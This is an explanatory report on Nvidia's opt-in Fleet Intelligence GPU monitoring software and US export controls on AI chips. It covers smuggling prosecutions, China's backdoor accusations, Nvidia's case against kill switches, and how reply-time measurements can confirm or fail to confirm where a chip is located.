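# Nvidia's opt-in GPU location verification software (Fleet Intelligence)

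## Why governments want to know where AI chips are

Fleet Intelligence is monitoring software from Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips. Data-center operators install it on their own servers to monitor their processors, and it can also indicate where those processors are. Nvidia released it as an optional tool in May 2026. It is free, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it will require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use the tool. Nvidia says the software already covers more than 100,000 processors.

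Those processors are GPUs (graphics processing units), which in this report means the data-center chips that companies use to train and run AI models. An operator's fleet is all the GPUs it runs, often many thousands across several sites. A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out AI computing power. The agent is the program that a customer installs on each server to collect data and send it to Nvidia's service. Most of this data is telemetry, meaning measurements that a machine reports about itself, such as temperature, power use and errors. Round-trip time is the time between sending a message to a machine and receiving its reply, which gives a rough idea of how far away the machine can be. Attestation is a signed statement from a chip about its identity and firmware (its built-in low-level software), which a verifier checks.

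Support for the software differs between generations of Nvidia's data-center chips, which are, from oldest to newest, Ampere, Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. In December 2025 an Nvidia official told Reuters that the location feature would come to Blackwell first, because Blackwell has more security features for attestation than Hopper or Ampere. Nvidia was still examining options for the two older generations. The H100 and H200, the chips at the center of the best-known American smuggling case, are both Hopper chips, so they would not be among the first to get the feature.

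### What the export rules require

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export rules. It began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has extended the restrictions unevenly since. Sending a chip above certain performance thresholds, or a server that contains one, to certain places or owners requires a BIS license. The main measure is total processing performance, which is roughly the number of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on.

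The current position rests largely on an interim final rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster set out its mechanics in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Together with an earlier rule on the H200, it leaves a seller of advanced chips facing roughly this:

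| Where the chip goes, or who gets it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo | License. BIS normally refuses, but judges exports of H200-class chips from the US to China and Macau case by case |
| A company elsewhere whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those countries | License. BIS normally refuses |
| Countries that BIS lists for national-security or missile-technology concerns (groups D:1 and D:4) | License |
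| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | License, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the US and the exporter reports the sale |
| A data center anywhere that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or the embargoed countries | License, case by case |
| Other countries | No license on account of the destination alone |

The rule about headquarters dates from November 2023. Without it, a Chinese company could buy chips through a subsidiary abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restated the rule on May 31 in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The five named countries are new. BIS added them in November because it sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there, meaning that lawfully sold chips are moved to a place or user the rules forbid. BIS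 can also remove countries from a group, and in July 2026 it announced that it would take the United Arab Emirates out of group D:4.

The control on remote computing is new as well. Before November, a Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could often rent time on one in another country. Now suppliers need a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides such customers with more than 12 million points of total processing performance. The H200 belongs to a class of chips with a ceiling of 21,000 points each, so the threshold equals about 570 chips at that ceiling, or a larger number of weaker ones. Data centers that already provide this much have 90 days from November 19, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that picks which products or posts to show users of online shops and social media.

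The same rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a Biden-era plan for worldwide chip licensing that BIS never enforced.

### The H200 decision and what became of it

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China in return for a 25% payment to the US government, Fox Business reported in *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China*. Newsday noted that the offer excluded the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips.

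BIS turned the announcement into law on January 15, 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Instead of presuming that it would deny a license, BIS would now judge each application on its merits, subject to conditions. Shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of what the maker had shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test samples before export. The buyer had to screen its own customers and keep unauthorized users off the machines. None of the conditions that BIS explained in the rule's preamble requires anyone to track a chip after delivery.

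Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress on July 14 that exports of the H200 to China had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). The first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. James reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) that US licenses allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of that allowance had to stay outside mainland China.

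Sales of licensed Hopper products then rose to $2.4 billion in Nvidia's third quarter before stopping. On November 17, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company's forecasts no longer included such sales, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that China had already been turning away most deliveries. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher, told the outlet that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chips.

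Nvidia earned $17 billion in revenue from China in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, before any H200 license existed, so a good deal of its equipment is in the country lawfully. Finding a GPU in China therefore does not prove that it was smuggled, and investigators still have to check whether a license covers that particular chip.

### How the seller loses sight of a chip

An export license covers a single transaction, but a chip can be sold or transferred many times. Nvidia's GPUs typically reach users inside servers that other companies build, and may pass through distributors, resellers and cloud firms on the way. Under US law, a later owner who re-exports a chip, or transfers it to someone else in the same country, may need a license just as the first exporter did. But an owner who intends to break this rule is unlikely to report the sale to BIS or Nvidia. Nvidia has publicly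 claimed that it cannot track its products after selling them, as Reuters noted in *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025).

### Documented cases

In a Houston case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. According to court documents summarized by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, in *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Prosecutors say the group falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who was receiving them, and that the chips went to mainland China, Hong Kong and other destinations. They also say more than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the scheme.

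The same investigation, Operation Gatekeeper, also led to charges against two more men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan. Prosecutors allege that Gong's associates obtained Nvidia GPUs through straw purchasers, who claimed that the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that need no license. They say the chips went to several American warehouses, where workers replaced the Nvidia labels with those of a fake company, "SANDKYAN", and prepared the boxes for export as generic computer parts. Yuan allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the relabeled chips for a Hong Kong logistics company, and agreed to tell them not to mention China. The authorities seized more than $50 million worth of GPUs across the whole operation, much less than the $160 million in Hsu's case alone.

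The alleged scheme worked by deceiving people who read forms and labels, which required no technical skill. Dennis, in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (2026), found the same combination of shell companies and false paperwork in four federal cases since 2025 that together involved hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Prosecutors in Singapore have also charged three people with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips.

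The Megaspeed case is much larger and much less settled. Megaspeed, a nominally Singaporean company with deep ties to China, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers and rented computing power to Alibaba and other Chinese firms, according to Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026). US authorities have also been investigating a suspicion, still unconfirmed, that some of the hardware itself went to China. Senators of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the company at a hearing on December 3, 2026 (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

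For years, Huang insisted that there was no evidence of chip smuggling, but his position had changed by the start of December. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he now admits some Nvidia chips ended up in China, and that Nvidia's defense is that it did not know. That defense depends on the seller being unable to see where its products go.

### How much gets through

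All estimates of AI chip smuggling are indirect. The most transparent, Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap of about $3.2 billion. One would expect such a gap if sellers in Malaysia hid or misdescribed shipments when exporting them, while buyers, with less to fear from Chinese customs, declared them truthfully.

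The evidence is circumstantial. Two countries' customs figures can differ for innocent reasons, such as when goods made in one country are shipped through another, and a gap in dollars does not show which chips were in the servers. The evidence also covers only one route. *Covert Compute* (2026), Kondi's study for the research organization C4ADS, uses Chinese government records, trade data and company records to map others, including purchases by universities. So $3 billion is probably better read as a plausible figure for Malaysia than as a total.

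Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. If that is anywhere near right, China gets a lot of computing power despite the export controls. But knowing a chip's location helps only with smuggling, because a GPU in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents over the internet is in the location listed on its paperwork.

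### Paper and site visits

Officials have so far relied mostly on declarations. The buyer states who will use the chips and where, the shipper states what is in the box, and the Houston case shows how easily people can falsify both. The alternative is to check in person. Nvidia carries out what it calls post-shipment verifications at customer sites and has promised to continue them. But a visit establishes only what was in the building that day, and someone has to decide which buildings to visit. Dennis points out that the agency that would do this for the government is short of money.

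Choosing which chips to inspect may be the harder part. Tim Fist, a former engineer who was then director of emerging technology policy at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters in May 2025 that BIS had "no idea" which chips to investigate once they were overseas. Location verification, which means checking where a chip is by evidence other than its owner's word, is meant to give BIS that information. That is why the White House has called for it and why a bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require it. Fist expected it to show only which country a chip was in. That would still let BIS separate the chips abroad that very likely had not been smuggled from those that deserved a closer look, and send its few inspectors to the second group.

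## What Nvidia announced in December 2025 and why it was optional

Reuters' *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) was the first public account of Nvidia's own attempt at location verification. The original version of the story relied on people familiar with the matter, who said Nvidia had built technology that could indicate which country its chips were operating in. They said Nvidia had demonstrated the feature privately in the preceding months but had not released it. Customers would choose whether to install it. It would use confidential computing, the hardware features that protect data in use and let a chip prove its identity and state.

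An Nvidia official, whom Reuters also did not name, said the company had built the software so that customers could track their chips' overall computing performance, as companies with large fleets commonly do. The official said the software would also use the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers to estimate a chip's location, about as precisely as other internet-based services can.

The official had said Blackwell would get the feature first, but Nvidia later extended the monitoring to older chips. Hopper was supported when Nvidia released the product in May 2026, and the release notes in NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* documentation show that version 1.4 added Ampere. At the May release, however, only Blackwell and Rubin supported attestation.

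### Settling the dates

Press accounts of the announcement differ by a day. In an updated story that the Malaysian newspaper The Star carried under the same headline, Reuters wrote that Nvidia had confirmed the technology on Wednesday, December 10, and had published a blog post the day after the exclusive. CNBC, in a report that Vietnam Star republished, also dated the post to Wednesday. So the exclusive came out on Tuesday, December 9, probably late enough in the American day that it was already December 10 in Asia.

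Only Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* puts the post on Thursday. That date is hard to reconcile with the other reports and may be the day the outlet covered the news. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location* (2025) was already online at 7:10 a.m. Eastern time on Thursday.

Reuters changed both the date and its description of the feature between two versions of its story. It first called the feature "an optional software update", in the version printed by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, and later "a software option". The later wording fits Nvidia's post better, because an update changes something already on a machine, and the post described a program that need not be there until the customer adds it.

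The opening sentence changed too. At first it attributed the location feature to unnamed sources, and a day later to Nvidia itself.

### What Nvidia confirmed

It is unclear what exactly Nvidia confirmed. Its statement to Reuters described a "customer-installed software agent" that would use GPU telemetry to monitor a fleet's health, integrity and inventory. Other outlets that asked got the same wording. *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling*, from the German technology site heise online, notes that Nvidia's reply to the site's question did not mention location. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* also notes this and adds that Nvidia did not deny the feature existed.

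Both articles seem to predate the blog post, but the post would not have helped them. Reuters did not quote the words in which Nvidia confirmed the location feature, so the public record of it comes down to what the official told one news agency. Sorted by origin, the claims look like this:

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The software could indicate which country a chip is in | Unnamed sources; Reuters then reported that Nvidia had confirmed it |
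| Nvidia had demonstrated the feature privately | Unnamed sources |
| The feature would draw on confidential computing | Unnamed sources |
| Communication delays would give a rough location | Nvidia official |
| Blackwell would get it first, with older chips under study | Nvidia official |
| The agent monitors health, integrity and inventory | Nvidia's press statement |
| Nvidia cannot control or disable chips through the service | Nvidia's remarks to Reuters and CNBC |
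| The service is opt-in, the agent will be open source, and customers can view their GPUs by compute zone | Nvidia's blog post |
| The GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology | Nvidia's blog post |

An official company statement about Nvidia's own product is decent evidence that the feature existed, but much weaker evidence that Nvidia had committed to shipping it. Reuters reflected this uncertainty by writing "if released". The distinction between having the feature and committing to ship it would matter once customers could see the finished product.

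### The blog post and its compute zones

Nvidia wrote its post, *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management*, as a product announcement for data center operators. The software would let them watch for power spikes, find hotspots and airflow problems before chips slowed down or aged early, check that servers had matching software settings, and spot failing parts. Its agent would send data from each server (a "node") to a portal on NGC, Nvidia's online platform for its software. Nvidia did not mention location verification, export controls, smuggling, reply times or confidential computing in the post.

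Location was a minor part of the announcement. Customers would be able to view their GPUs on a dashboard, either globally or by compute zone. Nvidia defined compute zones as "groups of nodes enrolled in the same physical or cloud locations". CNBC noticed that a screenshot in the post showed a machine's IP address and location.

Several outlets took this as confirmation of the Reuters story. Tom's Hardware reasoned that because the dashboard sorts GPUs into zones that represent particular sites, the software "can detect the physical location of Nvidia hardware". TechSpot wrote that the data could pinpoint where each GPU was operating, and Wccftech wrote that the service would track GPUs in real time.

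If an operator enrolls a thousand servers under the label "Frankfurt", a dashboard can show a thousand servers in Frankfurt without anyone having detected where they are. In the product that Nvidia eventually released, the zone is a label that the customer supplies. Such a label helps an honest operator find a broken server, but it gives an export-control officer only another statement by the owner, which location verification is supposed to replace.

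The outlets' mistake was understandable, because Reuters had just quoted an Nvidia official on a method that really would estimate location. They were probably right that the company had such a method, but wrong to read it into the post. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, read the post more closely and told CNBC that Nvidia had not specified whether the location data came from customer input, network data, cloud providers' records or something else. But he pointed out that the transmitted data includes network addresses, which may reveal a location in practice. Even if a service has no location feature, any machine that reports to Nvidia over the internet exposes some IP address, which Nvidia could look up in a database to get an approximate location.

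### The product was already on Nvidia's website

A stored copy of an Nvidia product page from December 8, the day before the Reuters story, already describes the monitoring service, then called GPU Health, so the service was not a response to the story. Customers could apply to an early access program and, if they qualified, install an agent on their GPU servers. The agent would take inventory, run health checks and report errors. It would also collect evidence about each GPU's integrity and sign it with certificates held on the device, using Nvidia's confidential computing technology.

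This was almost certainly the same product that Nvidia announced two days later and released in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence. One item in the December post, about hotspots and airflow, repeats the page word for word. The May announcement reuses the page's description of a "low-level, deployment-agnostic managed service" and, despite the new name, still refers in places to a "Health portal" and a "Health Service". Nvidia's remark to CNBC that "for GPU health" there were no features for remote control also makes more sense if it refers to a product rather than the condition of a chip. In May, Nvidia thanked early access customers including Lambda and IREN, two companies that rent out computing power.

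If so, the Reuters exclusive contained less news than it appeared to. Nvidia had already said publicly that it had an installable agent and that it used confidential computing to check chips. It had not advertised that it could combine these with a timing estimate to indicate a country. The page is also consistent with the official's account that Nvidia built the software for performance monitoring, though marketing copy cannot show what its engineers intended.

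### What "opt-in" meant

In December 2025, Nvidia promised that the software would be optional in several ways. Most basically, the data center operator would install the agent. GPUs would not arrive with the service running, and if their owner did nothing, they would send Nvidia no data through it. Nvidia also described the telemetry as "customer managed and customizable".

Nvidia promised to publish the agent's source code so that outsiders could examine it. By March 3, 2026, a version of NVIDIA's (2026) agent was public under the Apache 2.0 license, which allows anyone to read, modify and reuse the code. The agent builds on GPUd, an existing open-source monitoring program. Customers who distrust Nvidia can read the code to check what the agent collects before they run it, but the code does not show what Nvidia does with the data once it reaches Nvidia's servers.

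The service was also to be read-only. According to Reuters, this meant that Nvidia's servers could not write data back to the chip, and Nvidia wrote in its post that the software could not change a GPU's configuration or underlying operations. The company also told Reuters that its GPUs had no feature that would let Nvidia or anyone else disable them remotely. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Nvidia could not switch off smuggled chips even if it saw them appear in China, but thought the company could probably still use the data to work out how they had got there.

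Nvidia did not mention location verification in its post, so customers could not tell whether they could accept the health monitoring but refuse the location check.

Making the software optional left a gap in enforcement, because whoever controls the server decides whether to install the agent. TechSpot was confident that the software could pinpoint GPUs but concluded that it was unlikely to work as an anti-smuggling control, since operators could decline to use it.

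Nvidia did not explain, in the post or in its remarks to the press, why it left the choice to customers. One likely reason is that no rule required it to do otherwise. A Reuters story carried by BusinessWorld in August 2025 noted that the White House recommendation and the bills in Congress had not become a formal rule and that no technical requirements existed. This was still true in December. A monitoring service is also easier to sell to data centers as a tool than as an inspection. Nvidia had another reason to avoid anything compulsory, because it had spent the summer defending itself against an accusation from Beijing.

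### The accusation from Beijing

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and data security, summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20. The H20 was a less powerful chip that Nvidia had designed for China to stay within American export limits. A backdoor is a hidden way around a system's normal security controls.

The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for exported chips to carry tracking and location functions. It also said that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had disclosed that the technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely was mature (Xinhua, *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks*, 2025). TRT World (2025) reported that the regulator invoked China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information and asked Nvidia to submit supporting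 documents.

This was weak evidence about the H20. If anything, lawmakers asking for a function suggests that the chips do not already have it. A company may also be able to build a tracking system without having put one in a particular product. An Nvidia spokesperson told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune (2025), that its chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely.

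Still, there was some basis for the suspicion of covert tracking. In August, according to heise online, there were reports that American authorities had secretly placed trackers in shipments of AI servers from Dell and Supermicro, and that resellers in Asia were removing them before sending the machines on. Those trackers were added to equipment on its way to customers, so they aren't evidence of anything in Nvidia's chips, but a Chinese official who read about them would have had some reason to wonder whether the hardware contained other hidden trackers.

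### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia responded at greater length in early August. Its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, aimed at the US government as much as the Chinese government. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, the company issued the post in English and Chinese and used it to urge American policymakers to drop their proposals for hardware tracking.

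Reber's main argument is that a kill switch, a built-in control that can disable a chip remotely, would be a security risk. An attacker who discovers the control may be able to use it as the manufacturer or a government would, and users cannot remove it because it is built into the hardware. GPUs are used in medical scanners and air-traffic systems as well as in data centers, so one flaw could have effects in many places. Reber recalls that governments and industry moved quickly to eliminate the risk when researchers discovered the processor vulnerabilities Spectre and Meltdown, and adding a weakness on purpose would go against that practice.

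Reber's historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency promoted in 1993. It was supposed to provide strong encryption while preserving government access through key escrow, in which a third party keeps copies of the keys. Researchers then found basic flaws in it, and Reber argues that the mere existence of government access undermined users' confidence.

Reber also rejects the comparison between GPUs and phones, which have functions for finding or wiping them remotely that most people regard as protection. He argues that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". He adds that Nvidia has always supported software for diagnostics and performance monitoring that operates with the user's knowledge and consent.

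That passage describes nearly everything Nvidia would emphasize about its monitoring service four months later, in December, though it does not prove that the company was already preparing for the announcement. But by August Nvidia had told two governments which kind of tool it considered acceptable, and a compulsory or built-in tracker would have contradicted its own chief security officer.

Reber's argument is much stronger against remote shutdown than against location checks. Estimating a chip's distance from its response time does not require the ability to control the chip. Software experts cited by Reuters thought Nvidia could build location verification without compromising the security of its products. Reber objected most strongly to kill switches, but the Chip Security Act would not mandate them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature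 in exported chips* (2025).

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, argues that an approximate region is far less invasive than the data Nvidia's monitoring products already collect, such as power use, whose patterns could reveal when a company is training an AI model. The group sees little reason for customers who accept that collection for the sake of efficiency to object to a region check. This comparison leaves out consent, the sole basis of Reber's distinction, because customers choose to share their power data but would have no choice about location under the bill. According to Export Compliance Daily, some technology policy experts also worry that a location requirement could eventually lead to more intrusive controls on the chip.

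### Whether installable software answers the objection

The Chinese regulator's complaint expressed fears that Nvidia's chips contain something hidden and that someone in the United States could turn them off or track them. An optional program addresses some of these fears better than others.

The program itself addresses concerns about secrecy fairly well, because operators know it is there, can read its code and can remove it. Its read-only design is an appropriate response to concerns about remote shutdown, and the open code lets outsiders test part of it. But neither can settle suspicions about the hardware. Someone who believes that a chip has a secret function in its circuits or firmware will not be persuaded by the source code of a separate program, which leaves Nvidia with the awkward task of proving that no such function exists.

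The concern about tracking is harder to answer, because the service exists to send data about a fleet to servers run by an American company. Nvidia's reply is that operators have to consent. A Chinese operator who does not want to send the data can leave the agent off, and is then no more exposed than before the software existed. That fully answers the operator's concern, but it may not satisfy the Chinese government, which has its own data-security laws and might not want Chinese companies to consent at all.

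The reply also holds only while the software is optional. Beijing had objected to the location verification that American lawmakers wanted to make compulsory, and Nvidia's software showed those lawmakers that something similar was feasible. Under the requirement for foreign neoclouds that Martin reported in November 2026, the software can be just as visible and read-only, but those companies can no longer refuse it without consequences, so it is difficult to call it "controlled by the user" in their case.

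### Chinese reactions since

Chinese officials do not seem to have responded publicly to the December software itself. In its report on the announcement, CNBC said they had previously warned Nvidia against putting tracking features in its chips and, after a national security investigation into some of the chips, had stopped local technology companies from buying Nvidia's products.

China's clearest official statement since then came in April 2026, when its commerce ministry attacked a package of export-control bills that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had passed. Xinhua's *China warns against U.S. export control bills, vows to defend firms' interests* (2026) names one of them, the MATCH Act, which aims to align different countries' controls on technology. The ministry repeated the familiar complaint that Washington stretches the idea of national security and abuses export controls, and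 it predicted serious disruption to semiconductor supply chains.

Fear of tracking may have contributed to China's reluctance to accept the H200, but Beijing's wish to build demand for Chinese chips would explain much of it by itself. Nvidia also had not promised the location feature for the H200.

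## How reply times indicate where a chip is

The Nvidia official who told Reuters about the location feature in December 2025 said little about how it would turn communication delays into a location. Press reports a year later gave little more detail. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) mentions server telemetry and communications latency. 林 (2026) wrote in *輝達防走私新武器 10萬顆GPU可驗位置*, published on a Taiwanese news site, that the software estimates location from communication delay and other parameters, but did not name the other parameters.

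Nvidia has not published a technical account of how it measures reply times. But researchers used reply times to check where machines are long before Nvidia adopted the idea, and several have since worked out how to do this for AI chips. Their work shows what the method can establish if Nvidia uses it in the usual way.

### Turning a delay into a distance

The usual method needs a landmark, a server whose location the checker already knows. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a version for AI chips. The landmark sends a short message, the chip replies and proves its identity, and the landmark records how long the exchange took.

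A signal in optical fiber travels at about 200,000 km per second, roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The message has to go out and come back, so the delay limits how far away the machine can be:

distance ≤ (round-trip time − processing time) × speed in fiber ÷ 2

Processing time is how long the machine takes to prepare its answer. Each millisecond (ms) of round-trip travel time allows at most 100 km between the chip and the landmark, so the chip must be somewhere inside a circle around the landmark.

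If the checker subtracts more processing time than the machine used, the circle comes out too small and may leave out the chip's true location. Subtracting nothing is safer, because the circle is then larger than necessary but still contains the chip. The circle also grows because cables rarely run straight and messages wait in queues. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016), which describes a method for checking where websites are hosted, draws on earlier research that found a delay of about 5 ms at the network edge, where a machine connects to the wider internet. If all of that delay falls within the round trip, it adds about 500 km to the radius. Measuring repeatedly and keeping the fastest reply reduces the extra delay.

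The reliability of a reply time also depends on which end measures it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a design for chips with built-in compliance hardware, allows either the landmark or the chip to start the exchange. If an ordinary customer's machine did the timing, its owner could alter the software to report a shorter time. If the landmark does the timing, the owner can affect only the actual delay. The landmark's message must also contain something unpredictable, or the machine could send its reply before the message arrived. The cryptographic identity check is needed to establish whether the reply came from the GPU itself or from another computer.

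### An example from Singapore

Nvidia has not said where its servers are, but suppose it has one in Singapore and a customer says its GPUs are in Malaysia.

| Round-trip time | Greatest possible distance from Singapore | Where the chip could be |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | Singapore, the southern tip of Malaysia, nearby Indonesian islands |
| 8 ms | 800 km | Peninsular Malaysia, much of Sumatra, the far south of Thailand |
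| 20 ms | 2,000 km | Most of mainland Southeast Asia, with China's Hainan island at the very edge |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | Nearly all of Southeast Asia, and China as far north as Shanghai |

An 8 ms reply is consistent with the customer's account and rules out China by a wide margin, since Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore. Faster connections would not change this. Microwave links and hollow-core fiber carry signals at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, which raises the maximum distance to 150 km per millisecond of reply time, but a chip with an 8 ms reply time would still have to be within 1,200 km.

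The same reply does not show that the chip is in Malaysia. It could be in Singapore or Indonesia, which may not matter much to someone looking for chips diverted to China. A second landmark can narrow the area. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets an answer in 2 ms, the chip is within 200 km of that city, which rules out Singapore but leaves a strip of the Sumatran coast. Each additional landmark's reply time puts the chip inside another circle, and the chip must be where all the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) identifies converting delay into distance and combining the distances as technical challenges, and treats network-based methods as a complement to other evidence.

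Singapore is a convenient example because it is far from China. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would have to receive a reply within about 1.4 ms to show that the chip is not in China. The network edge alone can add more delay than that.

### Why a slow reply proves nothing

Erich Grunewald also uses Malaysia as an example in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. He says that with a timed reply, officials "can rule out that the chip is further away" than it should be. He does not suggest that they can rule out a nearer location, and the formula gives no way to do so.

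Distance is only one cause of delay. The line may be busy, the traffic may take a detour, or the owner may have programmed the machine to wait. A 40 ms reply received in Singapore could come from a chip in Shanghai or from one just across the border in Malaysia with a poor connection. *RIPE Atlas Measurements and Geolocation Providers* (Marques and Gasser, 2026) used reply times to look for false locations on the internet. It notes that slow replies are generally useless for this because the resulting circle of possible locations can cover a vast part of the globe.

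The test is therefore better at confirming an allowed location than at detecting a forbidden one. An honest operator in Malaysia can prove that its GPUs are near Singapore by answering a landmark there quickly. A smuggler in Shenzhen cannot answer that landmark as quickly, but can hide how close its GPUs are to a landmark in Hong Kong by delaying replies by a few dozen milliseconds. Landmarks are most useful near where chips are supposed to be. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of them near countries with a high risk of diversion.

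This limitation is less of a problem for export controls than it might seem. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), separates finding a chip anywhere in the world from verifying that it is not in a restricted country. IAPS considers the first problem unsolved in several respects but thinks a solution to the second is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible. A fast reply to a well-placed server is enough to show that a chip is not in a restricted country.

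Chips that cannot reply quickly enough become candidates for further checks, though many of these failures will have innocent explanations. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using timing as a continuous first check and turning to video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. They also note that the method works only after someone has installed a chip and connected it to a network, so it cannot locate a GPU in a warehouse or shipping container.

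### The lookup table

The Register, a technology news site, gives the most concrete account of how Nvidia might apply the method. An extract in Briefly's *Nvidia developing new service to track GPU health, location* describes the mechanism as not "particularly sophisticated". It is essentially like running a ping, the standard way to time a reply from another computer, and checking the result against a lookup table of expected ranges. The Register introduced this description with "From what we understand", so it is the site's understanding rather than Nvidia's specification.

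Such a table might record that machines at a certain site normally answer a certain server in 7 to 10 ms, with no need for the distance formula. The upper limit makes this hard to cheat, because a chip in Shenzhen cannot answer a server in Singapore, about 2,600 km away, over fiber in less than 26 ms. The lower limit adds little security, since a chip that is too close can delay its reply.

IAPS suggests that if a chip's reply time suddenly becomes longer or shorter than in past records, someone may have moved the chip. New cabling or a change in how networks exchange traffic could also alter the reply time.

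The table's limits could be based on physics or on experience with ordinary internet traffic, which is slower than the physical maximum. Suppose ordinary traffic covers 50 km per millisecond of reply time, instead of the maximum of 100. A checker using the lower figure would take a 20 ms reply to mean that the chip is 1,000 km away. But a smuggler with access to dark fiber, which is unused cable leased for private traffic, can avoid much of the normal congestion and many of the detours. Over a nearly direct line, a chip almost 2,000 km away could also reply in 20 ms, so it would appear to be only 1,000 km away.

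Avellar and Grunewald list dark fiber among the ways to evade location checks. Dark fiber would not defeat the strict formula, which already assumes the fastest possible trip through fiber. But the strict formula produces larger circles, so it confirms the locations of fewer honest customers. Nvidia has not said whether it uses the strict formula, the looser one, or a compromise.

Avellar and Grunewald also warn that an attacker who controls a landmark can falsify its measurements directly. If all the landmarks belong to Nvidia, the attacker has to break into Nvidia's servers, which is presumably harder than misconfiguring their own machine.

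### What "on par" with other internet services means

In Reuters' wording, the official said the estimate was "on par" with other internet-based services. PC Guide took this to mean that it would be about as accurate as IP geolocation, which looks up a machine's internet address in a database. That is probably right, since websites commonly guess a visitor's country this way. If so, Nvidia can usually identify the country and sometimes the city, but not the building.

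The comparison concerns precision, though, and the two methods use different evidence. Companies that sell IP geolocation group neighboring addresses into blocks and assign each block a location based on registry records, routing data, location lists known as geofeeds and, in some cases, reply times they measure themselves. A lookup returns the location stored for the address's block.

A location check based on a network address is fairly easy to evade, because the address belongs to a network connection and a server's owner can send its traffic through a connection somewhere else. If a smuggler in Shenzhen routed everything through a rented computer in Malaysia, Nvidia would see a Malaysian address. The detour would not defeat a timed test, because the message would still have to reach Shenzhen and return, and going through Malaysia could only lengthen the trip.

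IAPS similarly judges that address-based methods in general are probably adequate for an owner who is very worried about getting caught, such as a closely supervised international company, but not for one with a moderate or strong incentive to cheat.

GPS is usually accurate to within about 3 to 100 meters, but IAPS reports that someone can fake GPS signals with about $200 of equipment, and real signals may not reach the inside of a data center.

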